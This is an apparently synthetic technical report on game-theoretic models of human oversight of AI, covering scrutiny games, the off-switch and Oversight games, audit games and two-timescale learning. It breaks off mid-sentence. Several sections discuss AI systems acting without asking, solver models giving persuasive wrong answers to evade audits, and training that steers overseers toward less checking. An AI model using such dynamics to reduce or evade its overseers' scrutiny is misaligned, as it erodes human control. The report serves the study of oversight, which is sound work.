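# Batch-trained AI and slow-adapting human overseers: how relative speed decides between Nash and leader-follower outcomes

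## The oversight loop and the equilibria it could reach

Human oversight of AI means that people review, correct or approve what an AI system does. An overseer might be a programmer who accepts or rejects suggested code, a doctor who signs off on a drafted note, or a regulator's inspection team. Developers retrain the system, often on records of what its overseers approved and corrected. Overseers' trust in the system also changes over time, as does the amount of its work they check. Each side's changes alter what the other faces, and the two sides rarely change at the same speed.

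Game theory has two main accounts of where such a process could settle. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's behaviour is the best response to what the other is doing now. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, one side anticipates the other's reaction when it chooses, and the other then reacts. The two equilibria can differ, for example, in how much an AI does without asking and how much effort its overseers put into checking. Speed matters because a side that changes slowly may end up as the leader, even if nobody intended it.

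### One turn of the loop

Each cycle of the loop begins when a developer deploys a model. Overseers work with it, and the product logs their approvals, rejections and corrections. The developer trains a new version on that log and deploys it in place of the old one. Training is offline if it uses only this fixed log, with no new feedback from overseers until the next deployment.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a fast version of this loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject. Cursor trains another model, Composer, on reward signals drawn from billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and releases a new checkpoint every five hours. The company describes its approach as unusual, since most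 other providers train on static datasets. But the difference is one of degree, because even on a five-hour cycle, the training signal comes from what people did with a version that is about to be replaced.

On the AI side, the variable is the model's policy, meaning how the model tends to act in a given situation and, in particular, how far it goes ahead without asking. The policy changes in jumps because the weights stay fixed between deployments, however much the overseers change.

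The overseer's side is messier because trust, scrutiny and corrections can change independently. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports that AI-literate users who trusted a system more than usual also intended to delegate more to it, yet many kept some control even at high trust. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising AI agents, participants tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but did not make the check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their detection of defects varied a good deal. How closely people think they are checking, how much checking they do, and how much they catch can therefore differ. These differences can't be distinguished in a log of approvals, because careful and careless approvals are recorded the same way.

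### A scrutiny game with three outcomes

A small game, invented for this report, illustrates the equilibria. Its payoffs are simple enough that the game can be solved by hand, and none of its numbers come from data. The AI side picks a level of unchecked action $a$, from 0 to 1, which is how far the AI acts without asking. The overseer picks a level of scrutiny $s$, from 0 to 1, which is how much of the AI's work the overseer checks.

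The AI's payoff is $a - a^2/2 - s a$. The first two terms are the benefit of acting alone, which grows with $a$ but by less and less. The last term is the loss from corrections, which grows with both the amount of unchecked action and how hard the overseer looks. This payoff describes training and does not require the AI to have an inner motive. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "incentive" operationally, so that an agent has an incentive toward a behaviour only when the training signal locally makes that behaviour more probable.

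The overseer's loss is $a(1-s) + s^2/2$. The first term is the part of the action $a$ that escapes review, and the second is the effort of reviewing, which grows at an increasing rate as scrutiny $s$ rises.

A best response is the choice that serves one side best given what the other is doing. The derivative of the AI's payoff with respect to $a$ is $1 - a - s$, which is zero at $a = 1 - s$, so the AI does less alone as scrutiny increases. The derivative of the overseer's cost with respect to $s$ is $s - a$, so its best response is $s = a$, which means it checks in proportion to how much the AI does alone.

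A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other. Putting $s = a$ into $a = 1 - s$ gives $a = 1/2$ and $s = 1/2$.

An overseer who leads knows that the AI will respond to any $s$ with $a = 1 - s$, and so minimises $(1-s)^2 + s^2/2$. The derivative, $3s - 2$, is zero at $s = 2/3$, and the AI responds with $a = 1/3$. If the AI side leads instead, the overseer will respond to any $a$ with $s = a$, so the AI's payoff becomes $a - 3a^2/2$. This is largest at $a = 1/3$, and the overseer responds with $s = 1/3$.

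| Outcome | Scrutiny $s$ | Unchecked action $a$ | Escapes review $a(1-s)$ | Effort $s^2/2$ | Overseer's total cost | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Overseer-led | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| AI-led | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.278 | 0.167 |

The AI acts without asking one third of the time in both leader-follower outcomes, compared with half the time at the Nash equilibrium. When the overseer leads, the AI holds back because the overseer checks two thirds of its work. When the AI side leads, it holds back because acting without asking more often would bring more scrutiny. The overseer then does half as much checking and, with these payoffs, is better off than when it leads. Measuring only how often the AI acts without asking would not distinguish these two outcomes.

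In the leader-follower outcomes, unlike the Nash outcome, the leader has a reason to deviate. An overseer at $s = 2/3$ who sees $a = 1/3$ could save effort by relaxing to $s = 1/3$, and the AI's best response would then be to raise $a$ to $2/3$. In the AI-led outcome, the AI has the reason to deviate, since its best response to scrutiny of one third is again $a = 2/3$. Something has to keep the leader from adjusting to the follower's choice, which could be a published rule, a contract, or a slow rate of change. An AI-led outcome does not require a model that plans around its overseers. It can arise if the training process favours the level of unchecked action that scores well after overseers have reacted to it.

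Research on auditing uses both equilibrium concepts, and a paper usually chooses one at the outset. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an AI operator who has to remove people's data from a model on request and an auditor who inspects for compliance. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, the point where each side's best response meets the other's, although the equations are too complex to solve in closed form. In equilibrium the auditor always inspects to some degree, which keeps the operator from ignoring deletion requests altogether. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) instead makes the auditor a leader who sets the probability of auditing each report before several different followers react. The leader's guarantee has to hold at the worst equilibrium the followers might reach.

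### From the off switch to the Oversight Game

The best-known formal models of AI oversight build on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. The human knows, and if the robot waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off.

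Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 8, because a rational human blocks exactly the bad cases. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the human is rational, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The result depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. A robot that already knows the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and loses value whenever the human makes a mistake.

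*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a sequential game in which the robot moves and then the human replies. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the single round and the shared payoff but let each side know things the other does not. In their example, an assistant can see whether file-deletion code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system she has. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair earns an average payoff of 1. If it runs the old-style code without asking and waits only with the new-style code, the average rises to 7/4. So even an assistant that has the same goals as a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by not deferring. All of these games last one round and their rules fix who moves first, so learning speed plays no role in them.

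In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extended the setting to many rounds and let both sides learn. They put a small control layer around a pretrained agent without changing the agent itself. At each step the agent proposes an action. The AI player then chooses *play* (go ahead) or *ask* (defer), and at the same time the human player chooses *trust* or *oversee*. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees; otherwise the proposed action goes through. Overman and Bayati justify the simultaneous moves on the grounds that people cannot watch every decision in real time, so in effect they choose beforehand whether to look.

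Their main result concerns games with a shared potential, a single function that rises by exactly as much as any one player gains by changing its own policy. In such a game the value to each player splits in two:

$V_{AI} = \Phi + U_{AI}(\text{human's policy})$, and $V_{H} = \Phi + U_{H}(\text{AI's policy})$.

Suppose the AI gains by switching from ask to play in some situation. Its remainder, $U_{AI}$, depends only on the human's policy, which has not changed, so the potential $\Phi$ must have gone up. The human's value changes by the same amount, plus any change in $U_H$. If we also assume that $U_H$ does not fall when the AI asks less (the "ask-burden" assumption), then a move toward autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the human.

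This result depends on two conditions. The ask-burden assumption excludes cases where being asked is itself useful to the human, for instance because it keeps her in practice. The human's policy must also stay the same on both sides of the comparison. A companion theorem extends the guarantee to a sequence of such moves, in which the AI becomes more autonomous step by step, but it also holds the human's policy fixed. A fixed policy fairly describes an overseer who is very slow to react, but neither result covers what happens once she starts to trust more and check less.

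Overman and Bayati prove more for the case where both players receive an identical reward, made up of a penalty for safety violations and small costs for asking and for overseeing:

- If any fully safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is an equilibrium among safe policies. Neither player can lower the cost alone without giving up safety.
- Task performance drops by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss from a single correction and $\gamma$ is the discount factor on future rewards.
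- If every unsafe pair of policies violates safety with at least some fixed probability, a large enough penalty makes every best joint policy safe.

When the players' rewards differ from a common reward by at most $\kappa$, a weaker form of the guarantee about autonomy still holds, and the human loses at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$.

Another advantage of potential games is that players who improve their policies independently converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, which the experiments rely on. In a grid world with lava on the agent's usual route, violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, and both players ended up intervening at 28.2% of steps. A second experiment used 144 tool-use tasks, such as giving party guests access to a smart lock, and the players were two separately fine-tuned copies of one 30-billion-parameter language model. At risky steps, the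 AI asked and the "human" oversaw more than 99% of the time. At safe steps, the AI asked 3.9% of the time and the "human" oversaw 2.7% of the time. In a grid-world variant where the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking, the AI asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, still without violations.

No person took part in the tool-use experiment. Its two models learned at the same rate, as did the two grid-world players. So the experiments show that two equally fast learners can find a good equilibrium, but they do not vary relative speed.

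The game can also have a worse equilibrium. At the first risky step in the smart-lock task, acting without oversight has an 80% chance of a penalty of 40, an expected loss of 32, while asking and overseeing each add a loss of 3. If the AI plays and the human trusts, the pair's expected loss is 32. If only the AI switches to asking, or only the human switches to overseeing, that loss rises to 35. Playing and trusting is therefore a Nash equilibrium at that step, and so is asking and overseeing, which loses only 6. A leader who anticipated the other side's reply would choose the better one. In the experiment, both players began by asking and overseeing about 85% of the time at risky steps, which probably helped them reach the better equilibrium.

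These results do not cover the scrutiny game, because it has no shared potential. More scrutiny lowers the AI's gain from a little more unchecked action, while more unchecked action raises the overseer's gain from a little more scrutiny. A shared potential would require these two effects to be equal, but they have opposite signs. Without the convergence guarantee, the existence of a Nash equilibrium is little evidence of whether two learners would reach it.

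### Private information and a delayed response

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) kept the play, ask, trust and oversee choices, the simultaneous moves and the shared reward, but added private information on both sides, since only the human knows what she values and only the AI knows whether its proposal is sound. "Contextual bandit" means that each round brings a new situation that the previous action did not affect. The single-round case can therefore be solved exactly, though beliefs still carry over from one round to the next.

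In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a failing bracket that the floor operator cannot see. To her, the retrieval is worth +430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it is not, and she puts the chance of a bad rack at 0.30. Her expected value is positive, at $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$, so she would trust the robot even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack collapses.

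If both sides understood that the robot asks only when the rack is bad, the operator would infer from a request that the rack is bad and stop the retrieval. Asking would then be worthwhile whenever the robot's estimate of the probability that the operator cares about the hazard is high enough (above about 0.12 in the example), however rare bad racks are. Without that shared understanding, asking is worthwhile only if the operator's own estimate of the probability of a bad rack also exceeds 0.34. Tong attributes the avoidable harm in cases that meet the first condition but not the second to requests that are not credible signals.

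In the repeated version, the operator can learn passively from outcomes. Tong shows that the expected number of rounds before she becomes suspicious enough to intervene is at least $L/\eta$, where $L$ is how far her belief has to move and $\eta$ is the average information in one outcome. In the warehouse, one bad retrieval is enough, because even the mildest outcome on a damaged rack is twice as likely there as on a sound one. The robot can also ask before she is ready to listen. Tong assumes that she chooses whether to oversee from the belief she held before the request, so the request affects her only from the next round. Asking then has a drawback now and a benefit later, and the threshold for asking rather than never asking is $b^*/\gamma$, which is higher than the single-round threshold $b^*$ of about 0.12.

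This puts a lag on the overseer's side, but the lag is always one round, and the AI follows a fixed rule without retraining. Tong leaves open which long-run policy is best, including how to combine passive learning with signalling.

Agarwal and colleagues come closer to a process in which both sides really adapt. A "solver" model answers questions, either soundly or with something persuasive and wrong, and an "auditor" model decides whether to check. Under their main assumptions no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the solver is always sound, auditing is a waste; if nobody audits, misbehaviour pays. The only equilibrium is mixed:

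$p_{align} = (r_{catch} - r_{audit})/(r_{catch} + r_{fp})$, and $p_{audit} = \Omega/(r_A - r_M)$.

Here $r_{catch}$ is the auditor's reward for a catch, $r_{audit}$ and $r_{fp}$ are the costs of an audit and of a false alarm, $\Omega$ is the solver's gain from misbehaving, and $r_A - r_M$ is the difference in the solver's payoff between passing and failing an audit. A harsher penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium rate of auditing but does not change the rate of sound answers.

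They add that this equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor, so models that adjust gradually through training need not end up there. They therefore stop aiming for it and use a controller that keeps revising the rewards to hold the solver and the auditor near sound answers with little auditing. The controller adapts slowly, while the solver and the auditor both learn on the same fast timescale. On programming tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines.

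## What a difference in speed does by itself

Agarwal and colleagues put a slow controller in charge of two fast learners by design. Most overseers and AI developers adapt at different rates without having chosen to. Whether this makes the slower side a leader depends on what each side responds to as it adapts. If each side improves its own payoff while treating the other's current behaviour as fixed, they settle at a Nash equilibrium, however much their speeds differ. If the slower side also accounts for how the other will react, they settle at a leader-follower equilibrium instead. Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, are a partial exception.

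### What timescale separation means

Timescale separation means that one side adapts so much faster than the other that it nearly settles between two of the other's moves. The exact definition comes from stochastic approximation, the theory of procedures that improve an estimate in small, noisy steps. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates a theorem he first published in 1997 about two coupled variables:

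$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n\,[h(x_n, y_n) + \text{noise}]$, and $y_{n+1} = y_n + \beta_n\,[g(x_n, y_n) + \text{noise}]$.

Here $x$ could be the AI's unchecked action and $y$ the overseer's scrutiny. The functions $h$ and $g$ give the direction in which each would move without noise, and $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ are the step sizes for $x$ and $y$. Each sequence of step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the process can still travel any distance, but the squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. Timescale separation also requires $\beta_n/\alpha_n \to 0$, which means the slow side's steps become negligible next to the fast side's.

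A typical schedule makes each step size a power of the step number. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) uses $1/(k+1)$ for its slowest variable and raises it to powers between one half and one for the two faster ones. With a power of 0.6, the fast side's step is about 16 times the slow side's after a thousand steps and about 250 times after a million.

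In Borkar's argument, the slow variable $y$ hardly moves while the fast variable $x$ moves a long way, so we can treat $y$ as a constant when analyzing $x$. Suppose $x$ has exactly one stable resting point, $\lambda(y)$, for each value of $y$. By the time $y$ has moved noticeably, $x$ has already reached $\lambda(y)$, so $y$ in effect moves in the direction $g(\lambda(y), y)$. If that motion also has a single stable resting point $y^*$ and both variables stay bounded, the pair converges to $(\lambda(y^*), y^*)$ with probability one.

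Proofs of this kind have to show that the fast variable stays near its resting point as the slow variable moves. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for noise that depends on what happened just before, as it does when a learner's data come from a continuing interaction. If the slow variable is held constant, the fast variable is within any chosen distance of its resting point after some finite time. The proof applies this result over successive periods, and the slow variable moves too little in each period for the fast one to fall behind.

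Borkar's newer result covers cases where the fast side has several resting points or never settles. The slow side then responds to the fast side's long-run average behaviour, but there may be more than one such average, and Borkar leaves open which one the process selects. This could matter for oversight, since Agarwal and colleagues' solver and auditor had an equilibrium that was generally not a stable attractor. If a system keeps cycling, a slow overseer would be adapting to a mixture of behaviours that might not resemble what the system does on any particular day.

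The theorem takes the slow variable's rule $g$ as given and describes where that variable ends up. Whether the slow side acts as a leader depends on $g$.

### The scrutiny game at unequal speeds

Suppose each side in the scrutiny game moves in the direction that improves its own payoff, treating the other side's choice as fixed. The overseer's scrutiny then changes at the rate $e(a - s)$, and the AI's unchecked action changes at the rate $1 - a - s$. Here $e$ is the overseer's speed relative to the AI's, so the overseer adapts a hundred times more slowly than the AI when $e$ is 0.01 and a hundred times faster when $e$ is 100. Because the ratio is fixed, this setting is simpler than Borkar's and probably closer to how people and organisations adapt.

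For any $e$ above zero, both rates are zero only where each side plays its best response to the other, which is the Nash equilibrium, $s = a = 1/2$. The speed $e$ multiplies the overseer's entire rate, so it doesn't change where that rate is zero.

To check that the point is stable, we look at how each rate responds to small changes in $s$ and $a$:

$J = \begin{pmatrix} -e & e \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$, with trace $-(1+e)$ and determinant $2e$.

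A two-variable system returns to its resting point after a small disturbance if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. Both conditions hold here for every positive $e$. Since the equations are linear, the pair also returns from any starting point.

Speed does change the path. When $e$ is between about 0.17 and 5.8, the two sides spiral in, each overshooting as it reacts to the other. Outside that range, one side is fast enough to follow the other closely, and there is no spiral.

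Suppose the overseer is slow, with $e = 0.01$, and begins by checking 90% of the AI's work, while the AI acts alone 10% of the time. The AI stays close to its best response, $a = 1 - s$, as the overseer gradually checks less. After a little over 40 units of time, the pair reaches the overseer-led outcome, $s = 2/3$ and $a = 1/3$. But an overseer who takes the AI's restraint as given finds it wasteful to check two thirds of its work when it acts alone only a third of the time, so she keeps checking less until $s$ and $a$ are both $1/2$, the Nash equilibrium. Partway through, she would appear to be leading, although she is only slow to reach that equilibrium.

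The same reasoning applies to any game in which each side chooses a single number and, at the Nash equilibrium, each side's payoff curves downward in its own choice. The relative speed multiplies the determinant by a positive number, so it cannot change the sign, and the trace is negative at any speed. This argument fails when each side has many variables. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) studied a game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs and another with a finite set of situations. In both, it found a certificate that learners near a Nash equilibrium contract toward it for a moderate band of speed ratios, but not for extreme ones. A large difference in speed can therefore remove this guarantee, although the equilibrium may still be stable because the certificate is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

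The proof for the scrutiny game also assumes small, continuous adjustments. If the two sides took turns jumping straight to their best responses, scrutiny would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Updates in large batches, or epochs, therefore need a separate analysis.

### Counting the other side's reaction

The overseer in this calculation follows a partial derivative. She asks how her cost changes with $s$ while $a$ stays where it is. The total derivative adds the effect that works through the AI's reaction:

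$\frac{dL}{ds} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{da}{ds}$.

For the overseer's cost, $L = a(1-s) + s^2/2$, the partial derivative with respect to $s$ is $s - a$. Since the AI responds with $a = 1 - s$, each extra unit of scrutiny also reduces unchecked action by one unit, which lowers the cost at a rate of $1 - s$. The total derivative is therefore $(s - a) - (1 - s) = 2s - a - 1$.

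At the Nash equilibrium the partial derivative is zero, but the total derivative is $-1/2$, so a little more scrutiny would lower the overseer's cost once the AI had reacted. If she follows the total derivative, her scrutiny changes at the rate $e(1 + a - 2s)$, and the two settle at $s = 2/3$ and $a = 1/3$, the overseer-led outcome. The same calculation works for the AI, and both sides can also take each other's reactions into account.

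| Who counts the other's reaction | Change in scrutiny $s$ | Change in unchecked action $a$ | Resting point ($s$, $a$) | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $e(a - s)$ | $1 - a - s$ | 1/2, 1/2 | $2e$ |
| Overseer only | $e(1 + a - 2s)$ | $1 - a - s$ | 2/3, 1/3 | $3e$ |
| AI side only | $e(a - s)$ | $1 - 2a - s$ | 1/3, 1/3 | $3e$ |
| Both | $e(1 + a - 2s)$ | $1 - 2a - s$ | 3/5, 1/5 | $5e$ |

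All four resting points are stable at every speed, because the trace is negative in each row. So in this game an overseer who accounts for the AI's reaction reaches the overseer-led outcome even if she adapts faster than the AI. Being slower still matters because it makes her calculation accurate. The term $da/ds = -1$ describes the AI's response once it has finished adapting. If the overseer moves again before then, she is counting an effect of her last change that has not yet happened.

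When both sides account for the other's reaction, they settle at a point that is neither the Nash equilibrium nor either leader-follower equilibrium, because each acts as a leader and wrongly assumes the other will follow. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) reports a similar result for two leaders who act on conjectures. In its Leader's Dilemma game, the learning algorithm reached a stable point that was neither a standard Nash nor a standard Stackelberg equilibrium, although some runs came close to the Stackelberg equilibria.

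Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, turned the total derivative into a general learning rule. If the leader's cost is $f_1$ and the follower's is $f_2$, the leader moves against

$Df_1 = D_1 f_1 - D_2 f_1\,(D_2^2 f_2)^{-1}\,D_{21} f_2$,

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are derivatives with respect to the leader's and the follower's choices. The first term is the leader's ordinary gradient. The second multiplies how much the leader cares about the follower's choice, $D_2 f_1$, by how far the follower's best response moves when the leader moves. The follower's response depends on how strongly the leader's choice affects the follower's gradient, $D_{21} f_2$, and how sharply the follower's own cost curves, $D_2^2 f_2$. A follower whose cost curves steeply has more to lose by moving, so it reacts less.

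To use the rule, the leader needs derivatives of the follower's cost function as well as its own. An overseer using it would need to know how a model's training signal responds to scrutiny, and a developer would need to know how burdensome checking is for people.

In the simplest version of the algorithm the follower plays an exact best response each time. The leader is then just descending its own cost with the reaction built in, and under standard conditions on noise and step sizes it converges to a local leader-follower equilibrium, meaning one that holds against small changes in the leader's choice. In the two-timescale version the follower only takes gradient steps, and the leader's step sizes shrink faster than the follower's. Fiez and colleagues prove that this converges with probability one under four main conditions:

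- The gradients change smoothly, the noise averages to zero, and the step sizes satisfy the usual conditions on sums.
- For every choice the leader might make, the follower's learning has one stable resting point, which shifts smoothly as the leader's choice changes.
- The leader's own motion, with the follower always at that resting point, also has a stable resting point.
- Neither player's choices run off to infinity.

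A local version of the theorem needs these properties only near the equilibrium, but it also requires both players to start nearby. The second condition may be the hardest to meet in practice, because a model retrained under the same level of scrutiny could behave differently depending on its data or starting weights.

In general-sum games, where one side's gain need not be the other's loss, Fiez and colleagues warn that the players may circle indefinitely or settle at a stable point that is not a leader-follower equilibrium. These problems can arise because a small error in the follower's position can have a first-order effect on the leader's update at a resting point. In a zero-sum game it has no such effect, so the stability of each side can be checked separately. The scrutiny game avoids both problems because its costs are simple quadratics, so it gives limited reassurance about games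 with more complicated costs.

A leader can also count only part of the reaction. Fiez and colleagues compare their rule with LOLA, an earlier learning rule in which a player anticipates one learning step by its opponent instead of a full best response. They note that its resting points need be neither Nash nor leader-follower equilibria. In the scrutiny game, if the overseer counts a fraction $k$ of the AI's eventual reaction, scrutiny comes to rest at

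$s = (1 + k)/(2 + k)$.

This is 1/2 when $k = 0$, 3/5 when $k = 1/2$, and 2/3 when $k = 1$. An overseer who vaguely understands that scrutiny makes the AI more cautious would therefore end up partway between the Nash and overseer-led outcomes. This may describe most overseers better than either extreme does.

Some methods called Stackelberg omit the reaction term. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats two parts of a learning system as leader and follower. It gives both terms of the leader's gradient but keeps only the direct one and relies on a faster follower. In the scrutiny game, that procedure would end at Nash. Omitting the term does no harm when both sides minimise the same loss, because once the follower has minimised it, the loss's derivative with respect to the follower's choice is zero, and so is the missing term. The same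 is true of the identical-reward games that Overman and Bayati studied, at least where choices vary smoothly. If an overseer and an AI share a payoff, a difference in speed doesn't change the candidate resting points, though it could still affect which one they reach.

### Zero-sum games, where speed changes what is stable

In a zero-sum game, the follower maximises what the leader minimises. At the follower's best response, the derivative of the follower's payoff with respect to its own choice is zero, and so is the derivative of the leader's cost with respect to that choice. The reaction term in the leader's total derivative therefore disappears, leaving only the partial derivative. This means that learners who ignore each other's reactions can still come to rest at a leader-follower equilibrium if it is stable, which can depend on speed.

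Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example

$f(x, y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$,

where one player chooses $x$ to make $f$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. Both gradients are zero at $(0, 0)$, but this is not a Nash equilibrium. With $y$ fixed at zero, $f$ is $-x^2$, and the first player would do better by moving away in either direction. If the second player reacts, though, its best response is $y = 5x/2$. Substituting this gives $f = 5.25x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. So $(0, 0)$ is a leader-follower equilibrium with the $x$ player leading.

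When both players follow their own gradients and the follower, $y$, learns $\gamma$ times faster than the leader, the system has trace $2/\gamma - 2$ and determinant $21/\gamma$. At equal speeds the trace is zero and the players circle the point without reaching it. The point is stable if the follower is any faster than the leader and unstable if it is slower. Neither player computes the other's reaction at any speed ratio. A fast enough follower reacts to the leader's deviations, and so makes them worse for the leader, before the leader has gone far.

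Jin and colleagues prove that as the speed ratio goes to infinity, the stable points of this process are exactly the strict local leader-follower equilibria, except in some degenerate cases where the follower's payoff is flat in some direction. But for any finite ratio, some game has such an equilibrium that is unstable, and another has a stable point that is not a leader-follower equilibrium, whichever player leads.

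Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, showed that for any given game, a finite speed ratio is enough. Each strict local leader-follower equilibrium is stable above its own finite threshold, and stable points that are not leader-follower equilibria become unstable above some finite ratio. In one of their examples, where each player controls two variables, the leader-follower equilibrium is unstable at equal speeds and becomes stable once the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader. Strict local Nash equilibria in zero-sum games are stable at every ratio, so here too, a difference in speed does not move players away from them. A large enough difference adds stable points that are leader-follower equilibria but not Nash equilibria.

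These guarantees are mostly local. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a recent one, in which the players converge exponentially fast if they start close to the equilibrium and the step size and speed ratio are suitable. The games it considers lack the global curvature that would justify a stronger claim.

Human oversight is rarely zero-sum. In the scrutiny game, both sides do better at the AI-led equilibrium than at Nash. At Nash the overseer still cares about the AI's choice, since $\partial L/\partial a$ is 1/2, and the reaction term does not vanish. The zero-sum results would fit an inspector facing a system trained to gain exactly what the inspector loses, such as an automated red team rewarded for every fault a defender misses, but the mechanism they describe is absent from most other oversight.

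### Learning by trial after the other side has reacted

A slow learner can also take account of the other side's reaction without knowing anything about its payoff. She can try a change, wait for the other side to react, and see whether her own results improved.

Suppose the scrutiny game is at Nash and the overseer raises scrutiny from 0.5 to 0.6. If she judges the result at once, the AI is still acting alone half the time and her cost has risen from 0.375 to 0.380, so she reverses the change. If she waits for the AI to adapt, it acts alone only 40% of the time and her cost falls to 0.340, so she raises scrutiny a little more. By judging late she is in effect measuring the total derivative of her cost, and she will stop near $s = 2/3$. The outcome depends on how her measurement window, the time between making a change and judging its results, compares with the time the AI takes to adapt.

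Ratto, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium*, prove a version of this for general-sum games. In extremum seeking, a controller periodically nudges its setting up and down, measures its cost, and shifts the setting in whichever direction lowers that cost. In the paper, two such controllers share a system, and neither has a model of the other. In earlier work, the same equations converged to a neighbourhood of the Nash equilibrium. Ratto and colleagues changed only the rates, and the controllers converged to a neighbourhood of the leader-follower equilibrium instead.

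Four rates must be well separated. From slowest to fastest, they are the leader's drift, the leader's nudging, the follower's drift, and the follower's nudging. The important comparison is between the leader's nudging and the follower's drift. If the follower adapts within a single nudge, the leader's measured cost already includes the follower's reaction. If the nudge ends before the follower has moved, the leader measures only the partial derivative of its cost.

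In their quadratic example, the leader's cost is $x_1^2/2 + 2x_1x_2$ and the follower's best response is $x_2 = 2x_1 - 1.5$. The Nash equilibrium is at $(0.6, -0.3)$, where the leader's cost is $-0.18$. The leader-follower equilibrium is at about $(0.33, -0.83)$, where the leader's cost falls to $-0.50$. In the Nash run, the leader nudged at 10 radians per second and the follower at about 14, and both drifted much more slowly than they nudged. For the leader-follower run, Ratto and colleagues kept the leader's nudging rate at 10, raised the follower's to about 707, and made the follower's drift about a thousand times faster. They also slowed the leader's drift by 60%. The follower's speed mattered most, because it determined whether the leader's measurements included the follower's response.

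They also simulated the Fish War, a standard model of two countries fishing the same stock. When the countries adapted at similar rates, they ended near the Nash equilibrium, taking 0.3 and 0.9. When the follower adapted faster, they ended near the leader-follower equilibrium, where the leader takes about 1.19 and the follower about 0.02. This game does not satisfy the assumptions of their theorem, so the result is shown only in simulation.

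The theorem also requires a far larger difference in speed than the simulations used. It guarantees that the pair ends up closer and closer to the leader-follower equilibrium only if the follower's drift rate grows exponentially and its nudging rate grows faster still. The proof covers two players with one setting each, smooth costs, and a follower with a single best response. Human overseers differ from these controllers in ways that probably matter. They change their scrutiny irregularly, often for reasons unrelated to cost, and their records of past costs are noisy. In the example above, the whole signal was the difference between 0.375 and 0.340.

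A difference in speed alone leaves the Nash equilibrium in place when learners respond to the other side's current behavior. But a learner who judges each change by its eventual results can become a leader just by being slow, without intending to lead or understanding why the strategy works.

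## When the slower side becomes the leader

If a slow learner can become a leader by judging its results late, then the order of play depends on how often each side updates. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) models this idea. In strategic classification, a decision-maker uses an algorithm to sort people, and the people adapt to get a better result. For example, a bank scores loan applicants, and some open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Earlier work assumed that the decision-maker always moves first and that people respond at once. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time.

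### Epochs and the order of play

The running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it, so the filter leads. If the company instead retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers' weekly results depend on a filter that has already adapted to them. They do best by choosing emails that will make the retrained filter as favourable to them as possible, so they lead. Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logging back on.

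An epoch consists of one update by the slower side followed by $\tau$ updates by the faster side. Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker proactive if it updates more slowly than the people it classifies, and reactive if it updates faster. The decision-maker chooses its speed, while the people's speed is fixed.

Let $\theta$ be the decision-maker's model and $\mu$ the people's combined behaviour. The people's loss is $R(\mu, \theta)$ and the decision-maker's is $L(\mu, \theta)$. The people are "no-regret" learners, which means that their average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single choice they could have stuck to. With a proactive decision-maker, this has to hold within each epoch, against a model that stays the same:

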